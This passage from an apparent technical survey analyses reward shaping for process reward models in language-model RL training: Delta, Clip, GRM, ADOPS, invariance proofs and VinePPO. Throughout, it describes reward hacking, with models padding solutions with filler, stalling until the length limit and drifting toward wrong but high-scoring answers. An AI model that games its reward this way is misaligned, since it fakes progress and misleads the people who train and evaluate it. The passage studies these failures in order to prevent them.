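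$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

They use $\log S(t)$ as the potential. The reward for step $t$ is the forward difference of this potential, $\log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log(1 - h(t))$. A step with a 10% chance of a fatal error earns $\log 0.9$, or about −0.105, and a step with no such risk earns 0.

With this potential, filler can never receive a positive reward, because each factor in the product is at most 1 and so $S(t)$ never rises. An ordinary PRM's score can rise after filler, and in the worked example the first filler step raised it by 0.15. The rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, because the potential of the bare question is $\log 1 = 0$. Since the terminal potential is not zero, solutions with a higher estimated chance of being right receive a higher total.

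Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Without a success reward, accuracy was 77.8% with their rewards and 71.6% with an ordinary PRM. The success reward alone gave 76.2%, and combining it with their rewards gave 80.4%. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became long and highly repetitive. This did not happen with their rewards.

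These results favour the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of subtraction, because the two reward models also had different training objectives. Some of the test sets are also very small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy was 43.3% (13 correct) without the success reward and 33.3% (10 correct) with it.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also uses the forward difference, with the score of a reward model for reasoning quality as the potential. It sets the score of the bare question to zero, so the rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The researchers can therefore skip the intermediate scores and use the final score as a single reward. This saves computation but turns the process reward into an outcome reward from a learned model.

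*SHAPE* (2026) keeps the comparison between stages and adds a discount factor that depends on the length of each segment of reasoning, so the signal reflects both the rise in potential and the number of tokens used. Even a fixed discount slightly penalizes padding. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a filler step that leaves the potential at 0.95 receives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.95 - 0.95 = -0.0095$, whereas the undiscounted difference would be 0.

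### Clip, alone and with Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, Clip, which involves no subtraction between steps. It compares each score with a threshold $\eta$ and pays

$$C_t = \min\big(r(p_t) - \eta,\; 0\big).$$

A step that scores at or above the threshold earns 0, and a lower score earns a negative reward. With a suitable threshold, most steps earn 0 and the PRM only penalises poor ones. In the worked example with $\eta = 0.85$, only the second step earns a nonzero reward, −0.05. The total is therefore −0.05 with or without the filler.

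Clip penalizes low-scoring filler, which raw scores would reward. At this threshold, the step "nothing", which scored 0.13 in the raw-score run, would lose 0.72. In the tests on edited solutions, the return under Clip fell further as Gao and colleagues added more repetition. However, Clip does not penalize high-scoring filler. Penalties also still accumulate, so a long solution with many difficult steps just below the threshold loses more than a short one.

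The researchers combine the two mechanisms by clipping the scores first and then applying Delta to the clipped values. The later terms cancel as before, so the process part of the reward-to-go for every step except the last is only that step's own penalty, $\min(r(p_t) - \eta, 0)$. For the last step it is 0.

This combination removes much of Delta's bias toward filler. In the example, the filler and the real third step both get 0 after clipping, so the 0.1 difference between them disappears. The combination also removes the incentive to delay the ending, because no step can receive more than 0, which is what the last step receives. Filler keeps an advantage only over real steps that score below the threshold. A difficult but necessary step with a score of 0.7 would get −0.15, while filler at 0.95 would get 0.

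### Training results

Gao and colleagues first tested these mechanisms on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, whose accuracy had fallen by more than half in one epoch of training with raw scores. They trained it for five epochs under each reward and reported the final model's accuracy on MATH.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
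| Success reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success reward + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

All three versions prevented the collapse, which is the clearest result in the study. Any remaining incentive to write filler under Delta didn't ruin training within five epochs. A slower effect is still possible, and the penalty for drifting from the original model would also have limited the effect of that incentive.

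The improvement over the success reward alone is much smaller. Delta raised greedy accuracy by 0.10 points, or 5 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Clip lowered it by 0.28 points, and the combination raised it by 0.86 points, or 43 problems. If the two models' errors were independent, a difference like this would have a standard error of about 0.9 points from chance variation in the test questions alone. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would need the results for each problem. The gains in sampling accuracy were somewhat larger, at 0.91 points for Delta, 1.15 for the combination and 1.35 for Clip.

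For the other five models, Gao and colleagues report results only for Clip and Delta together, so the evidence for Delta alone comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The next table shows greedy accuracy on MATH and the change from adding Clip and Delta to the success reward. The last two columns give the change in sampling accuracy on MATH and in greedy accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Success reward (%) | With Clip and Delta (%) | Change | MATH sampling change | GSM8K greedy change |
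|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.58 | 31.44 | +0.86 | +1.15 | +1.06 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.26 | 70.94 | +0.68 | +1.84 | +1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.34 | 76.78 | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.14 | 60.54 | +0.40 | +1.78 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.42 | 76.00 | −0.42 | +0.97 | +1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.16 | 83.38 | +0.22 | +1.27 | +0.15 |

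The average gain in greedy accuracy on MATH is 0.36 points. Gao and colleagues report a consistent improvement with only one exception, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which did worse with the process rewards than without them. Their detailed results contain two more exceptions, both for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its greedy accuracy on GSM8K, reported in an appendix, fell from 87.72% to 87.64%, and the share of MATH problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.40% to 83.22%. These losses are tiny, as are several of the gains.

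Sampling accuracy on MATH improved for all six models, by 1.24 points on average. Chance is a less likely explanation when every model improves, although these models are closely related. The result also suggests that the process rewards mainly make a model's randomly sampled answers more reliable, with less effect on its single most likely answer.

Comparisons with the untrained models overstate the benefit of the process rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's sampling accuracy on MATH rose 28.46 points after training with process rewards, from 52.76% to 81.22%, but training with the success reward alone raised it to 79.95%. The untrained model scored low partly because it tended to produce strange characters when sampling, a problem that either kind of training largely fixed.

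Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars, so they don't directly measure how much results vary between runs. Their tests of batch size give some idea. With only the success reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.58% with batches of 1,024 questions and 8 solutions per question, and 30.66% with 2,048 questions and 4 solutions per question, which is the same total number of solutions. The 0.08-point difference is almost as large as the 0.10 points that Delta added. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 questions raised greedy accuracy by 1.08 points, more than twice the gain from Clip and Delta on the same model.

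## What the invariance guarantee requires

Researchers often claim that subtracting successive scores does more than stop filler from accumulating reward: it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The argument comes from the 1999 theorem. Forward differences change the return of a solution with $T$ steps from $R$ to

$$R' = R + \gamma^{T}\Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_0).$$

If $\Phi(p_T)$ is zero, the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount, $\Phi(p_0)$, so the best policy doesn't change. This also holds when the trainer penalises the model for drifting from its original version, as Gao and colleagues do, because shaping doesn't affect that penalty.

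The argument has four premises:

- the potential depends only on the prefix;
- the differences use the same discount factor as the task;
- the trainer optimises the full return;
- the potential of a finished solution is zero, or at least the same for every solution.

An ordinary PRM violates the last premise unless researchers step in, because it scores a finished solution like any other prefix.

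### Prefix, discount and full return

A PRM that scores each step before the next one exists meets the first premise, but a judge that reads the whole solution before scoring its steps may not. Suppose such a judge scores the prefix ending at step 2 at 0.9 when a real calculation follows and at 0.6 when filler follows. The process part of the reward-to-go for step 3 is $-\Phi(p_2)$, so the calculation gets −0.9 and the filler gets −0.6. Training would then favour the filler because it lowered the score of earlier work.

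A mismatch in the discount brings back part of the old incentive to pad. If the task discounts rewards by $\gamma$ but the trainer pays the plain difference $\Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1})$, the extra rewards add up to

$$-\Phi(p_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(p_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(p_T).$$

The middle term is the sum of the raw step scores, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a filler step near the start that scores 0.9 adds almost 0.009. The opposite mismatch, a discounted difference in an undiscounted task, penalizes each filler step by the small amount calculated in the previous section. When the difference and the task both use 0.99, this penalty cancels out, because filler also delays the loss of potential at the end, which makes that loss smaller. With $\gamma = 1$ throughout, as in most language-model training, neither problem arises.

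The third premise is that the training algorithm credits each step with its reward-to-go, which includes the rewards for later steps. In the padded solution from the previous section, the forward difference is 0.15 for the first filler step and would be 0.05 for the real third step. Later rewards cancel the 0.10 gap, so both choices have a reward-to-go of −0.80. A trainer that credited each step only with its own difference would leave out those later rewards and push the model towards filler.

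### The potential of a finished solution

In a discounted task that never ends, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(p_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, but it remains when the task ends, as a language model's solution does. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the best policy. In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worse end state whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

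The same thing can happen with two solutions to a mathematics problem. In the invented example below, a correct answer earns 1, there is no discount, and the potential is twice the PRM's score. The question scores 0.5, so its potential is 1. Each solution has two steps. The correct solution uses an unusual method and scores 0.30 after the first step and 0.35 at the end. The wrong solution looks conventional and scores 0.90 and 0.95.

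| Treatment of the finished solution | Correct: shaping rewards | Correct: return | Wrong: shaping rewards | Wrong: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential from its own score | −0.4, +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.8, +0.1 | 0.9 |
| No shaping reward for the last step | −0.4, 0 | 0.6 | +0.8, 0 | 0.8 |
| Potential of 0 | −0.4, −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8, −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Potential of 1 for every solution | −0.4, +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.8, −0.8 | 0.0 |

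The wrong answer gets more total reward in the first two rows. Grześ had earlier proposed the rule in the second row, but in 2017 he explained that it only moves the problem back one step, because the total then depends on the potential of the last unfinished prefix. Setting the final potential to zero works because it cancels whatever the solution gained along the way. For example, the wrong solution gains 0.8 for its first step and loses 1.8 at the end.

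Grześ also showed that, without discounting, a non-zero potential for finished solutions is guaranteed to leave the policy unchanged only if it is the same for every solution. With discounting, even a constant potential affects how solutions are ranked. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a final potential of 1 is discounted to 0.90 after ten steps and 0.61 after fifty, so it favours short solutions beyond any preference for them in the task itself.

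The harm from a non-zero final potential depends on the reward weights. A wrong solution gets a higher total reward than a correct one only if its final potential is higher by more than the success reward. Gao and colleagues give success a weight of 5, so final scores between 0 and 1 could not put a wrong solution ahead of a correct one. They could still give two correct solutions different total rewards when their success rewards are equal, which is enough to change the set of optimal policies.

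When a model can't always be right, counting the final score as potential can make training favour a less accurate policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1. One policy succeeds 40% of the time and ends with an average score of 0.5, and another succeeds 30% of the time but ends at 0.9. Their average total rewards are 0.9 and 1.2 before subtracting $\Phi(p_0)$, so training favours the second. If a correct answer earns 5 instead, the totals are 2.5 and 2.4, and training favours the first.

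When the final potential is set to zero, the last step of a promising solution loses most of the potential built up before it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated robot tasks. The method learns a potential from a small model's judgments about pairs of images, sets that potential to zero in every terminal state, and keeps it below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the final move still has a positive reward.

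### Solutions cut off at the length limit

Some solutions hit the model's token limit before they reach an answer. Grześ's condition covers these too. The state where a run stops is terminal for that run, so its potential must be zero even though the text is unfinished. If another run continues past the same state, the state can keep its ordinary potential in that run.

An implementation that zeroes the potential only when the model gives an answer would reward stalling. Suppose the question has a potential of 0.5, a correct answer earns 1, and the model has reached a prefix with a potential of 0.9. If it answers, its total return is 0.5 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. If it instead writes filler that holds the score at 0.9 until it reaches the length limit, its total return is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Stalling therefore has the higher expected return whenever the model has less than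 a 90% chance of answering correctly.

A PRM that judges correctness can give 0.9 to a prefix without errors even when the model has little idea how to finish. If the model keeps that potential at the cut-off, stalling earns more than answering whenever the chance of success is below 18%, even with a success weight of 5, so the problem remains on difficult questions. With a potential of zero at the cut-off, stalling returns −0.5, the same as a wrong answer.

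### A proof for rewards that depend on correctness

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* contains a published claim of invariance that fails these premises. The researchers trained a Thinking Reward Model on pairs of correct solutions to judge which was better reasoned. They then used it in reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = S\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(q)\big),$$

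where $S$ is the success reward, $q$ is the model's score for the finished reasoning, $\sigma$ maps that score to a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.2$. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* includes a theorem that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the success reward alone.

The proof has two parts, which use different potentials. In the first part, the potential of a prefix is its score if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. This breaks the first premise, because the same prefix can lead to a right answer in one solution and a wrong one in another. The differences along a correct solution add up to the score of the finished response, which is the intended bonus. This sum varies from one correct solution to the next, but it would have to be constant for the invariance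 argument to be valid.

In the second part, the researchers drop the dependence on correctness and follow the 1999 proof. They subtract the weighted score from the optimal value of each prefix, then show that the new values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a step equal to its reward plus the best value afterwards. The algebra works until the end of the solution, where the value must be 0 because no further reward is possible. The subtraction instead gives the negative of the finished response's weighted score. Setting that score to zero would repair the proof but also remove the bonus.

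The theorem is therefore false as stated. Two correct solutions with $\sigma(q)$ values of 0.9 and 0.3 would earn 0.98 and 0.86. A policy that always writes the second is optimal under the success reward but not under the new one.

Because the reward depends on correctness, a weaker guarantee holds. Every correct solution earns more than every wrong one, so if some policy can answer every question correctly, any policy that is optimal under the new reward must do so too. If the model can't answer every question correctly, the reward may still favour a small loss of accuracy. A policy that is right 50% of the time with an average $\sigma(q)$ of 0.1 earns 0.41, while one that is right 45% of the time with an average of 0.95 earns about 0.45. The loss is limited because a policy's expected reward always lies between 80% and 100% of its success rate. A policy that earns at least as much as one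 that is right 50% of the time must be right at least 40% of the time.

Full invariance would also have defeated the researchers' purpose. They introduced the score so that training would favor efficient proofs over redundant ones, which the success reward can't tell apart. The flaw in the invariance proof doesn't invalidate their training results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the score-based reward to the success reward raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning benchmarks, and from 20.4% to 24.2% in mathematics.

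### Delta on a labelled dataset

Delta fails the invariance test for a different reason. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step. The model chooses that step, so the total can differ between solutions. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, measured how often this matters in a fixed dataset, but their extended abstract reports no training run.

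The dataset comes from Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*. They took 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. Removing solutions that were too long or unreadable left 84,098. A larger Llama model, given the correct answer, looked for the first incorrect step in each solution. The researchers labelled the steps before the error 1 and the incorrect step −1, and discarded any later steps. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with the labels for 83% of the solutions marked fully correct and 70% of those marked as containing an error.

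Forbes and colleagues used these labels as process rewards and added a success reward of 1 for a correct answer. They compared each solution's return with the highest positive return for the same question. In the table, a positive is a solution that reaches this maximum. A false positive is a solution that reaches it with a wrong answer, and a false negative is a solution with a correct answer that does not reach it. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

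| Outcome | Raw scores | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 7.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| False positives | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True negatives | 44.6 | 34.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| False negatives | 44.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The columns for GRM and ADOPS, the two replacements that Forbes and colleagues propose, show that 52.2% of the answers were correct. Under raw scores, only about one correct solution in seven reached the maximum, and the rest made up 44.8% of all answers. Many of these probably lost to longer correct solutions. A correct solution with five good steps returns 6 and one with eight returns 9, so the shorter one counts as a false negative even if every wrong answer scores lower. This is still an incentive to pad solutions, but it is a less serious fault than a preference for wrong answers.

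Delta nearly eliminates the false negatives but has four times as many false positives. Forbes and colleagues don't explain these figures, so this explanation is inferred from Delta's total. With these labels, the total is 1 for any solution with a sound first step and at least one more labelled step. A correct solution of this kind returns 2 and a wrong one returns 1. For correct solutions with a flawed first step, Zeng and colleagues kept only that step's label. Delta gives no reward for a solution's only labelled step, so these solutions return 1, less than the other correct answers. Few solutions go wrong at the first step, which fits the 0.6% of false negatives.

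A wrong solution with a return of 1 can't match a correct one with a return of 2. Most false positives must therefore come from questions with no correct solution in the dataset, where all the wrong solutions with a sound first step tie for the maximum. If solutions are spread evenly over the questions, 13.5% corresponds to about 780 questions that the small Llama model never got right in roughly 15 attempts, which is plausible. Under GRM the same wrong solutions also tie, but at a return of 0, so the maximum is not positive.

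On this reading, the 13.5% greatly overstates how often Delta ranks a wrong answer equal to a correct one. The result also depends on the weights. With Gao's success weight of 5 and scores between 0 and 1, a correct solution returns at least 5 under Delta and a wrong one at most 1, so Delta's total can affect only the order within each group.

### GRM and ADOPS

Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, cancels every process reward within the same solution. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe the original method, in which the trainer subtracts each process reward exactly once, at the same step or a later one. The version for language models is simpler. The trainer waits until the solution is finished, calculates the mean process reward, and subtracts it from the reward for every step:

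$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} F_k.$$

A solution with four good steps labeled 1 and one bad step labeled −1 has a mean label of 0.6. Subtracting the mean gives rewards of 0.4 for each good step and −1.6 for the bad one, which add up to 0. The return is then the success reward alone, so the errors in the table must be zero. If every step is labeled 1, every step gets a reward of 0 and the solution gets no process signal.

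Subtracting the mean causes the same difficulty as Delta when the trainer uses the reward-to-go. An early step's reward now depends on later steps, through the mean, and the policy gradient ignores that part of their effect. In the padded example from the previous section, the unpadded solution has a mean score of 0.8625 and the padded one a mean of 0.9. At the point where the model chooses between filler and the real third step, the process part of the reward-to-go is

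$$1.75 - 2 \times 0.8625 = 0.025 \quad\text{for the real step, and}\quad 4.60 - 5 \times 0.9 = 0.10 \quad\text{for filler.}$$

The filler solution leads by 0.075, although both solutions have a process total of 0. Training on the total instead would remove this lead, but also the PRM's influence. Forbes and colleagues compared only totals, so their analysis couldn't reveal the problem.

ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) leaves a process reward alone unless it would disturb the ranking. The trainer first finds the highest process return available from a prefix, $U^*$, which can't be less than 0. In the 2025 version, Forbes and colleagues take this maximum over behaviour that is optimal for the task itself, which here means correct solutions. The trainer then applies one of two corrections:

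- if the answer is wrong and its process return is at least $1 + U^*$, the trainer lowers it to just below that level, by a small margin $\epsilon$;
- if the answer is correct and its process return is below $U^*$, the trainer raises it to $U^*$.

The next table applies the rule once, to whole solutions labeled 1 or −1. The highest process return among the correct solutions is 8.

| Solution | Process return | Return with success reward | Correction | Final return |
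|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 8 good steps | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Correct, 5 good steps | 5 | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| Wrong, 12 good steps and 1 bad | 11 | 11 | −2 − $\epsilon$ | 9 − $\epsilon$ |
| Wrong, 4 good steps and 1 bad | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two correct solutions now tie for first, and the long wrong one has dropped just below them. Unlike GRM, ADOPS allows the process total to differ between solutions, as it does here between the two wrong ones.

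The original ADOPS estimated these quantities with critics. The version for language models needs no critic because it works from finished solutions, but it still needs $U^*$. In a fixed dataset, the trainer can look up the maximum for each question. During training, it has only the solutions sampled so far, and beyond the first step or two a prefix usually belongs to just one of them. The trainer therefore has to estimate $U^*$, and the correction can be no better than that estimate.

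### Limits of an unchanged optimum

Policy invariance preserves whatever the success reward favours, including correct answers with bad reasoning. In the VersaPRM data, 52.2% of solutions have a correct answer, but only 43.9% have no step labelled incorrect. At least 8% of the solutions therefore reached the right answer despite a step that the larger Llama model labelled incorrect. Some of those labels are wrong, but GRM and ADOPS give all of these solutions the same total as a flawless one. A researcher who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to change the optimum, as the Thinking Reward Model does.

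Preserving the optimal policies also doesn't make learning faster. Forbes and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Agents trained with the plain exploration reward scored higher than agents trained with GRM, although only GRM guarantees the same optimal policies as the game itself. A related method, which subtracts all the exploration rewards at the end of the game, never scored a point. Because later rewards are discounted, the final subtraction must be larger to cancel early rewards. After 1,000 moves at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward from the first move becomes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. The version of GRM for language models has no discount, so its penalties don't grow this way. Forbes and colleagues found that ADOPS did better than the earlier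 optimality-preserving methods, and a variant that phased in the corrections during training also beat the plain exploration reward.

With potential-based shaping, an inaccurate potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still change the model that training produces, because a training run stops long before the optimum. Müller and Kudenko argue that such a potential reduces only the gain in learning speed and doesn't risk a worse policy, which is true only of the optimum. An optimal policy for MATH would answer every question correctly, whereas Gao's 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at about 31%. At that stage, two rewards with the same optimum can lead to different models, because they give different weight to the choices the model is still getting wrong. In the table, ADOPS provides an extreme case by placing the long wrong solution only $\epsilon$ below a correct one,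 whereas the gap would be 1 with the success reward alone. The correct answer is still optimal, but the reward gives a model choosing between the two almost no push toward it.

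## The difference as a reward and as an advantage

Trainers can use the score difference $\Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1})$ as a reward or as an advantage. If they treat it as a reward, they sum the differences from each step onwards and train the step on that total, and the PRM has no effect on the average update. They can instead treat a step's own difference as its advantage and ignore the later ones, in which case the PRM's scores determine which steps become more likely.

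### Differences as rewards

With no discount, zero terminal potential and a success weight of 1, the reward-to-go from step $t$ is $S - \Phi(p_{t-1})$. The potential is only a baseline, so it drops out of the expected gradient:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(S - \Phi(p_{t-1})\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid p_{t-1})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} S\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid p_{t-1})\right].
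$$

This holds whether the PRM is excellent, poor, or just a fixed random number for each prefix. It is a stronger result than policy invariance, which concerns only the optimum, because the average update is the same with or without the PRM at every point in training. Any benefit from the PRM must therefore come from less noise in the updates. With PPO, the average updates are only approximately equal after the first update on a batch, because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage.

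Suppose the policy succeeds from some prefix with probability $v$, and the potential there is $b$. The average squared weight on the next step, a rough measure of the noise, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-b)^2\big] = v(1-v) + (v-b)^2.$$

The average squared weight is smallest when $b = v$. Without a potential it equals $v$, so shaping reduces it only if $b$ lies between 0 and $2v$. On a hard problem with $v = 0.1$, a PRM that judges correctness might rightly give an error-free prefix a score of $b = 0.9$. The average squared weight then rises from 0.1 to 0.73, so an accurate judgment of correctness makes the updates much noisier.

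The benefit also depends on the baseline already in use. If a trainer subtracts both a group average and a PRM score, and each equals $v$, the combined baseline is $2v$ and the average squared weight is $v$, the same as with no baseline.

### A single difference as an advantage

A step's true advantage is the rise in the policy's own success probability, $V(p_t) - V(p_{t-1})$, where a finished solution has a value of 1 or 0 according to its answer. If the potential is $V$, the difference is exactly the advantage. For any other potential, the expected push at a prefix $p$ is off by

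$$\sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid p)\,\big[\Phi(p,a) - V(p,a)\big],$$

where $(p,a)$ is the prefix after adding step $a$. The score before the step doesn't appear, because it is a baseline. An error that is the same for every candidate step also cancels, so a PRM that overrates all of them by 0.2 does no harm. The exception is a prefix where some candidates end the solution. A checker scores those correctly, so overrating the unfinished ones encourages the model to keep writing.

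Suppose the model answers a question in two steps. It first either sets up an equation or describes a plan, with equal probability, and then writes its answer. The question has a success probability of 0.6 and a PRM score of 0.5. The last three columns show the average weight that training puts on the first step. All the figures are invented.

| First step | Success probability | PRM score | Differences as rewards | PRM difference as advantage | True difference as advantage |
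|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Describe a plan | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Equation minus plan | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

When the differences are rewards, the plan receives 0.4 and the second step receives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 on average. The PRM's mistake cancels out in the total, which is −0.1. When the PRM difference is the advantage, the trainer uses only the plan's 0.4 and ignores the later −0.5, so it makes the plan more likely even though the plan halves the chance of success.

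If one parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the equation, the expected gradient is a quarter of the gap in the last row: 0.1 for differences as rewards, −0.05 for the PRM difference and 0.1 for the true difference. The two PRM methods give the same values at the second step. For instance, after the equation, a correct answer gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.7.

Using a single difference removes the effect of luck in later steps. The variance of the first-step gradient from one sampled solution is 0.14 with the success reward alone and 0.0525 with differences as rewards. With the true difference, it is 0 because both choices happen to give exactly 0.1. The PRM difference also gives a low variance, 0.0225, but the average gradient points in the wrong direction. Some methods deliberately accept a bias and measure progress under a different policy.

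### Initial values, critics and λ

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003, reposted in 2011) helps explain what shaping does when the trainer also learns values. It compares two agents that learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return from every action in every state. One agent receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its estimates start higher by $\Phi(s)$. The paper proves by induction that the same experiences change both agents' estimates by the same amounts, so the estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. Because that difference is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing those actions, such as taking the best one or sampling by a softmax, gives each action the same probability for both agents.

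A potential is thus an initial guess that experience can overwrite, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start too low, finding a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Even a perfect guess may not help much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world and found that the benefit depended on the initial estimates. With this potential, the best actions are worth 0 after shaping, so if untried actions also start at 0, the agent can't tell the best actions from untried ones. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) notes that the equivalence assumes the same sequence of samples and calls this assumption unrealistically strict.

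PPO has no table of action values, but its critic plays a similar part. Let $C(p)$ be the critic's output when it trains on shaped rewards, and let $U(p) = C(p) + \Phi(p)$, with both set to 0 for a finished solution. The one-step error that PPO uses to build advantages is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1}) + C(p_t) - C(p_{t-1}) = r_t + U(p_t) - U(p_{t-1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward without shaping. Only the sum of the PRM score and the critic's output matters. Shaping therefore amounts to giving PPO a critic that starts from the PRM's score and learns a correction. Once the correction is accurate, $U = V$ and the PRM no longer affects the advantages at all.

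How much the PRM matters before then depends on $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1 in generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way of computing PPO's advantages. GAE adds up later errors with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step. With only a success reward and no discount, this gives

$$
\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \lambda^{k-t}\delta_k = \lambda^{T-t} S + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \lambda^{k-t}\, U(p_k) - U(p_{t-1}).
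$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the middle term vanishes, leaving the success reward minus a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the single difference $U(p_t) - U(p_{t-1})$, or $S - U(p_{T-1})$ at the last step. Values in between mix the two. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, similarly describes it as shaping the rewards with the value function and then applying an extra discount of $\lambda$.

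In the two-step example, with the critic still at 0, the first-step gap in favour of the equation is $0.4\lambda - 0.2(1-\lambda)$, so training favours the equation if $\lambda$ is above one third and the plan if it is below. In longer solutions, the success reward has less weight at the early steps. At $\lambda = 0.95$ per step, it keeps only 38% of its weight at the first of 20 steps, and later values of $U$ make up the rest. PPO usually applies $\lambda$ to each token, so 0.95 reduces the weight to about 36% after 20 tokens, and an answer a thousand tokens away has almost no direct effect.

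*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best for mathematical reasoning. Its tests of the critic suggest why. The paper compared the critic's prediction at each prefix with a success probability estimated from 256 sampled completions. The predictions explained 70–90% of the variation in these estimates, which is normally a sign of a well-trained critic. Yet when used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic performed near chance for most of training. Such errors between neighbouring steps bias a single difference, though they do no harm in a baseline. A PRM that looks accurate across many solutions could fail in the same way.

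### Values from fresh rollouts

VinePPO avoids a learned potential by measuring the policy's success probability directly. For each training solution, Kazemnejad and colleagues:

- split the text into steps;
- gave the current policy each prefix and sampled nine completions;
- took the fraction of correct answers as the prefix's value;
- gave every token in a step the value after the step minus the value before it.

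The trainer uses the completions only to estimate values, not to update the policy. Even one completion per prefix gives the correct gradient on average, because errors in the estimates cancel over many samples. More completions reduce the noise. In the two-step example, nine completions per prefix give a variance of about 0.012, compared with 0.0525 when the differences are used as rewards.

VinePPO samples nine completions per prefix, so with roughly eight steps per solution, it generates about 70 extra completions for every solution in the training batch. For the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath, an average training step on MATH took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO. For DeepSeekMath 7B, it took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO, although VinePPO saved the 112 GB of memory that PPO needed for its critic.

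Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO's better updates more than made up for its slower steps. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH with 9 times fewer training steps for RhoMath and 2.8 times fewer for DeepSeekMath. They report that this took 3.0 times less time for RhoMath and 1.51 times less for DeepSeekMath. The average step times agree with the DeepSeekMath figure but imply a saving closer to 1.9 times for RhoMath. VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K, with larger gaps on MATH.

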